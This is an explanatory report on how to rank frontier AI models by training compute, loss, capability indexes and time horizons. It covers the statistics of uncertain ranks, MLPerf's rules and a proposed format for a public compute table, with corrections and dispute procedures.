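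Comparability depends on who ran the tests and how. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added its own benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index can't be ranked against scores on the public index, even though the two scales look alike.

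Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, a point below Opus 5.5 and three below Fable 5.2. Tools and the amount of computation used to run a model can change results considerably, so gaps this small can't establish which company's model is better. An independent tester could give every model the same tools and budget, but would have to decide whether to set that budget in tokens, time or money.

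Gaming is a bigger problem for an index in a league table than in Kaplan's proposal, because it is easier to make a model look strong than to make a good product look weak. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The training experiment with Chatbot Arena data showed that a score can rise without any gain in general knowledge. Combining many benchmarks helps somewhat, because a developer would have to prepare for all of them, but the largest companies can afford to do that.

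Epoch AI's study of faster progress found no acceleration on one of its measures, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. If so, the faster growth on other benchmarks partly reflects which skills developers chose to train. That isn't cheating, since customers may want those same skills, but it means that an index measures the skills its benchmarks cover.

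An index can also hide differences between developers if readers look only at the best score in each period. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, separates the public index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it was the same change happening later. The data are too sparse to settle this, but a table of each developer's history would at least let readers notice the question.

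### Time horizon as a headline figure

METR's *time horizon* has a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it as the length of task that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR records how long skilled people take over each task, tests the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against length. If an agent completes most one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour tasks and few of the 30-hour ones, its time horizon is about eight hours.

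Readers can grasp the difference between time horizons of one hour and eight hours more easily than the difference between 137 and 149 points, although an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours or takes eight hours to finish. The agent fails half of the tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in many jobs.

The study that introduced the measure found that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and that growth might recently have sped up. With a seven-month doubling time, going from six hours to eight takes about three months, so two models that look far apart may be separated by only a few months of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's later tests of public models.

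The figure is expensive to keep up to date. Measuring a 30-hour horizon would require tasks that take skilled people longer than 30 hours, and METR would have to find and pay those people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay some results and that METR may skip some models. The current version of the measure uses a larger set of tasks than the original from March 2025, so a table shouldn't mix results from the two.

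A time horizon is a narrower measure than a capability index because most of its tasks involve software. A model could rank first because it programs well and still be worse than its rivals at writing or medical questions. The focus on software is useful for forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research.

### Which figure answers which question

The table compares the four measures as headline figures.

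| Measure | What outsiders can do without the developer's help | Main omission | Cheapest way to rise in a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate it, often with an error factor of 3 to 30 | Quality of methods and data | Change which operations count |
| Pretraining loss | Very little for closed models, because they can't test the base model | Post-training and tools | Train on text like the test |
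| Capability index | Test any released model | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover | Train on tasks like the benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Test released models, at high cost | Most work outside software | Train on similar software tasks |

Of these measures, a capability index is the best for ranking finished models by what they can do. It includes the effects of reinforcement learning, and an independent tester can calculate it even if the developer publishes nothing. Its weaknesses are serious when two models are close in capability, but compute can put models in the wrong order even when they are far apart, as it does with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

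Loss is more useful for tracking one developer's base models over time, because the developer can keep the tokenizer and test text the same. It could become a good measure for comparing developers if they agreed on a secret test and gave an independent body access to their base models. Microsoft's figure shows that such a comparison is technically possible, but Microsoft had a rival's dataset and the same tokenizer.

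Compute is still the more relevant figure for judging cost and resources. A table could also list a model's loss and index score separately. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* similarly reports one set of results for the base model and another for the finished one. With separate figures, a reader can see whether a developer's latest gain came from a stronger base model or from later training.

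## Publishing the figures: ranges, classes and rules

Whichever measures a table includes, its compiler has to decide how to print compute figures that may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and whether to number the rows.

### How uncertain figures become uncertain ranks

Suppose one model has an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and another 2 × 10^26, each with a 90% range that extends a factor of three either way. The first total could easily be as low as 10^26 and the second as high as 6 × 10^26. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the first model truly used more compute is

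P = Φ(ln(3 ÷ 2) ÷ (√2 × σ)), with σ = ln(3) ÷ 1.645

Here σ is the standard deviation of each error, 1.645 is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that covers 90% of a bell curve, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z standard deviations. This gives σ = 0.668 and P of about 67%, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the table has the two models in the wrong order.

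The table repeats the calculation for other error ranges. The last three correspond to Epoch AI's confidence labels, and the first is roughly what an audit might achieve.

| 90% range of each estimate | Chance that the model at 3 × 10^26 is truly larger | Gap between two estimates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 99.5% | 1.3 times |
| Factor of 3 | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Factor of 10 | 58% | 26 times |
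| Factor of 31 | 55% | About 130 times |

The order is more reliable if both estimates contain the same error. A compiler might assume 40% utilisation for two runs on one developer's cluster when the true figure was 30%. Both totals would be a third too high, but their ratio would still be 3 to 2. The chance that the first model used more compute rises to 73% if the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 91% if the correlation is 0.9. If the whole error is shared, the order is certain, even though each total could still be wrong by a factor of three.

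Shared errors usually affect one developer's models more than other developers'. If a compiler has overestimated the training compute of all Anthropic's models for the same reason, the table may rank them correctly against each other but too high against OpenAI's. A table should therefore record which assumptions its estimates share.

The top entry in a table is the most likely to be an overestimate. If ten models each took exactly 10^26 FLOP and their estimates had independent errors of a factor of three, the largest estimate would typically be about 2.8 × 10^26 and the smallest about 3.6 × 10^25. The table would show a clear leader and a nearly eightfold spread where no difference exists. Real models do differ, which weakens the effect, but the top model still tends to be one whose compute was overestimated. Compilers should therefore expect to revise the top entry down more often than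 up as better information arrives.

### Evidence from schools, surgeons and countries

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in tables of public services. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) analysed the A-level results of 21,654 students at 325 English schools and colleges. After adjusting for the students' earlier exam results, they estimated that about two-thirds of all pairs of schools were too close to separate.

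They also examined the first 17 heart surgeons on New York State's published list of named surgeons. The surgeons' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were, ran from 1.04% to 5.45%. Despite that fivefold spread, only three surgeons differed significantly from the state average, and only five could be placed confidently in the upper or lower half of the ranking. Other researchers had found that 46% of the state's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year.

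Goldstein and Spiegelhalter then tried a model that pulls uncertain figures towards the average, which corrects for the tendency to overestimate leaders. In their data on Scottish health boards, this made the individual figures more accurate but also brought them closer together, which made the ranks even less certain. They concluded that a ranking can help to pick out extreme cases for further study but can't be used to judge each institution, and that any published ranking needs a "health warning". Similarly, the top rows of a compute table would be a list of models to audit first.

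Their paper also offers a remedy for the common mistake of assuming that two figures are indistinguishable if their ranges overlap. Ranges that extend a factor of three either way overlap until one estimate is nine times the other, but a 6.4-fold difference is already significant at the usual 5% level. Goldstein and Healy had worked out how to draw narrower bars that stop overlapping once the difference is significant. For these estimates, the bars would extend a factor of 2.5 either way.

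*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for calculating a range for each rank. A compiler would compare each model with every other model in the table, using margins wide enough that all the comparisons are right at once with 95% probability. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly larger. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models in the table minus the number that are clearly smaller.

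The next table does this for five invented models whose compute estimates have independent errors of a factor of three. Because each model is compared with four others, one estimate has to be about ten times another to be clearly larger.

| Estimate, FLOP | Models clearly larger | Models clearly smaller | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
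| 4 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 2–5 |
| 1 × 10^25 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

Three of the five models could be in first place, even though the largest estimate is 50 times the smallest. If audits reduced the errors to a factor of 1.2, a gap of just under 1.5 times would be enough to show which of two models used more compute, and all five ranks would be exact.

Mogstad and colleagues found that some real rankings are reliable. In the 2018 PISA reading tests, which compare 15-year-olds across countries, Estonia came first of 36 countries with a range of ranks from 1 to 6, and only seven countries could plausibly have been in the top three. But a ranking of 50 American urban areas by their effect on the later incomes of children who moved there was almost useless. Seattle came first with a range of 1 to 44, and any of the 50 could plausibly have been in the top five. The errors in the urban estimates were large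 relative to the differences between areas, as they are in compute estimates.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter simulated many plausible sets of results and recorded how each institution's rank varied. But Mogstad and colleagues show that a common form of this approach, the bootstrap, can give ranges that are too narrow when there are more than two entries, and that it does badly when some entries are close together. This is a serious drawback for compute, because most of the leading estimates in Epoch AI's list are close together. Compilers don't have to program Mogstad and colleagues' method themselves, because the R package *csranks* calculates the ranges (*csranks*, 2024).

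Neither method can correct a badly judged error range. The sampling error in results for schools and surgeons can be measured, but the factor of three in a compute estimate is an analyst's judgement. If the true total falls outside that range more than 10% of the time, the ranks will be less certain than the table suggests. The best check is to compare old estimates with totals that developers disclose later. Disclosure also reduces uncertainty more here than it would for a school, because one reliable number from the developer can remove most of it.

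### Five publication designs

| Design | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ranks | Easy to read, and justified for audited figures | Turns small or imaginary differences into places |
| Ranks with ranges | Readers can see which places are settled | Journalists may quote the rank and drop the range |
| Bands by power of ten | No false order among similar models; edges match the legal thresholds | Models near an edge can be in the wrong band |
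| Separate lists for disclosed and estimated figures | Readers know which numbers developers stand behind | Neither list covers the whole field |
| Several columns with no overall order | Serves readers with different questions | Others will produce a ranking from it |

Bands are reliable only if the estimates are fairly accurate. If estimates were spread evenly across a band, about 77% would be in the right band with an error range of a factor of three, but just over half would be with a factor of ten. With the factor-of-three range, a model estimated at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle of the band from 10^25 to 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, has a 92% chance of belonging there, while a model estimated at exactly 10^26 has a 50% chance of being above the line. An entry near an edge should therefore show both bands.

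Separate lists have a precedent in Epoch AI's early data, where Rahman and colleagues put models without confirmed compute in their own table. For that table, they began with models published since 2022, left out small ones and those fine-tuned from other models, and then checked the rest by hand for signs that they were below 10^23 FLOP. With separate lists, however, the model that ranks first depends on which developers disclose their compute. Llama 3.1-405B is seventh in Epoch AI's list of estimates but would be at or near the top of a list of totals published by developers.

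Leaving out an overall order doesn't stop people from ranking. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter observed that the British media immediately ranked hospitals whenever officials published figures on them. In AI hardware, companies rank themselves. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) recounts that when the industry group MLCommons published results for running finished models in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places, each using different systems and tests. A compiler who offers no order lets whoever has the most to gain choose the ranking that makes the headlines.

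Given the errors in current figures, a public table is best organised into bands of compute. It could list disclosed and estimated figures separately, group each list into bands and sort the models in each band alphabetically. For readers who want more detail, a column could show the range of ranks each model could hold. Exact ranks would make sense for the disclosed list once auditors had checked most of its figures.

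### What MLPerf does to keep entries comparable

MLCommons also runs MLPerf Training, which measures how long different machines take to train the same models. Everyone trains on the same data until the model reaches a set quality, so submitters can't win by stopping early with a worse model. Because training involves chance, each submitter runs the test several times, drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the averages still vary by roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for others.

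The tests cover only a small part of a real training run. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, 1,024 of its newest chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, against 8.03 minutes for the same number of its previous generation. The faster run used about 71 chip-hours, whereas training the original model took 2.8 million chip-hours on older chips. The round's seven tests included a new one for reinforcement learning, so a standard task can be defined for post-training as well as pretraining.

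MLPerf submitters enter one of two divisions. In the closed division, they must use the same model as the reference version and can change few settings. For one test, AMD lists only three settings that can be changed, and the model's rate of improvement must match that of reference runs. If a model reaches the target after fewer passes through the data than the reference, MLCommons adjusts its time to the expected number of passes. The open division allows a different model, and its results go in a separate table.

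MLPerf's 2024 rules require each submitter to review at least one other entry before the results are published. A reviewer who finds a problem files an objection that cites the lines of code and the rule they break. The submitter can fix the problem, and a committee settles any disagreement, with one vote for each submitting organisation. The committee can move an entry to the open division or have it withdrawn. The rules allow members to vote on their own entries, on the grounds that their competitors have votes too.

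Even with these controls, companies choose which tests to enter. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* found only one test in the November round that allowed a clean comparison of three systems, and that test used just eight chips per system. A compute table would have the same problem if developers could choose which models to report.

A compute table could base its closed division on a shared calculation, since it can't set everyone the same task. Developers in this division would fill in a standard form with the tokens, active parameters and precision for each stage, and the compiler would calculate the total. Developers that gave only a total, calculated under their own counting rule, would go in the open division. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that MLPerf's results began to state numerical precision in June 2026 and that future rounds will require it, which is a good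 reason to include it on the form from the start.

Peer review would transfer less well. MLPerf's reviewers can inspect all the code, which becomes public after the round, but AI developers would be unlikely to show rivals their training logs. Competitors could still challenge the arithmetic and the public inputs, while an auditor examined the logs. MLPerf's timing of withdrawals is not worth copying. In the 2024 schedule, submitters see everyone's results 19 days before their last chance to withdraw their own, so a company can drop an entry after learning that it lost.

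### One complete entry

An entry for Llama 3.1-405B, the well-documented open model used as an example earlier, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Llama 3.1-405B, after post-training |
| Developer and release | Meta, July 2024 |
| Headline figure | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Range | 3.2–4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 either way (compiler's judgement) |
| Band | 10^25 to 10^26 |
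| Status | Disclosed |
| Counting rule | Version 1.0: pretraining plus post-training; a multiplication and an addition are two operations; equal weight for every precision; no repeated operations |
| Pretraining | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, disclosed |
| Post-training | About 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one stage, estimated; no figure for other stages |
| Synthetic data | No figure |
| Method | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens |
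| Cross-check | 31 million H100-hours, which implies 34% utilisation at 16-bit precision |
| Sources | Meta's paper (total); Erben and colleagues (post-training); R&D World (chip-hours) |
| Checked by | The compiler, using published inputs; no outside audit |
| Last check | 5 December 2026 |
| Revision history | 1.0, 5 December 2026: first entry |

The range is narrower than the factor of three that Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows, because two methods agree and the inputs are public. Some uncertainty remains because nobody outside Meta has seen the logs and the estimate omits some post-training. The known post-training stage is too small to change the headline figure when rounded to two digits.

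An entry needs to name its method because the same inputs can give different totals. Epoch AI works through the example of the original Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the six-times rule to all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18, 38% more. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in the model's lookup tables. The two methods agree more closely for large modern models, which have a much smaller share of their parameters in such tables.

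The "checked by" field should also state when software filled in an entry and no person reviewed it. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the numerical precision of the models in its database, and the language model was wrong for 4% of a test set of 192. That error rate is low for research on trends, but choosing 8 bits instead of 16 can double a hardware estimate.

### Rules for gaps, corrections and disputes

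Compilers should keep a row in the table for a developer without a figure, marked "no figure", with a reason such as "declined", "no reply" or "not yet researched". The reason is useful because some gaps are the compiler's fault. Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 languages besides English, and their Chinese searches found many large models they hadn't known about. Missing figures also widen the range of ranks a model could hold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP lacks eight figures, so the top model among those with figures could in principle rank anywhere from first to ninth.

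Before publishing its own estimate, a compiler should send it to the developer and allow a fixed time for a reply, perhaps two weeks. If the developer doesn't reply, the compiler should put the figure in the estimated list. If the developer gives a limit instead of a total, the entry should include that limit. For example, Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cap that model's range at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's later statement about most of its 2026 models didn't name any of them, so it belongs in a note on the company.

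Unreleased models should be listed provisionally, with an expiry date. MLPerf does something similar with its "preview" category for hardware not yet on sale. The submitter must later submit a product that customers can buy and match its earlier result, usually in the next round that is at least 140 days away. If it doesn't, MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. A compute table could likewise accept a total for a model still in training, but drop it if the developer hasn't released the model or confirmed a final figure within a year. Since developers don't announce every large model, the table's title should refer to "known" models.

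Corrections should state exactly what changed. When MLCommons (2026) announced the results of its June round, it misspelled the names of two companies. It reissued the announcement the same day, and MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026) opens with the wrong and right spellings of both names. A compute entry's revision history should show the old figure, the new one, the date and whether the reason was an error, a change in the counting rule or additional training. Without the reason, a reader might think that a developer had trained a model further when the compiler had only corrected a token count. Each edition should also stay available unchanged, so that people can check a ranking as it stood when somebody quoted it.

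Small errors don't justify reordering a table. MLPerf's committee can waive a problem only if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the order of the entries, and the submitter must fix it next time. For compute, publishers could waive errors below 5%, which would fit the Frontier Model Forum's tolerance for omissions, unless the correction would move a model into another band.

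Anyone should be able to dispute a figure if they name the field they think is wrong and supply evidence. MLPerf sends serious complaints about published results to an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short, confidential report for the committee. The publisher of a compute table should make the decision and the reasons public, with any trade secrets removed. Until there is a decision, the entry should keep its figure, with a note that it is disputed, so that a developer can't remove an unwelcome number just by objecting to it.
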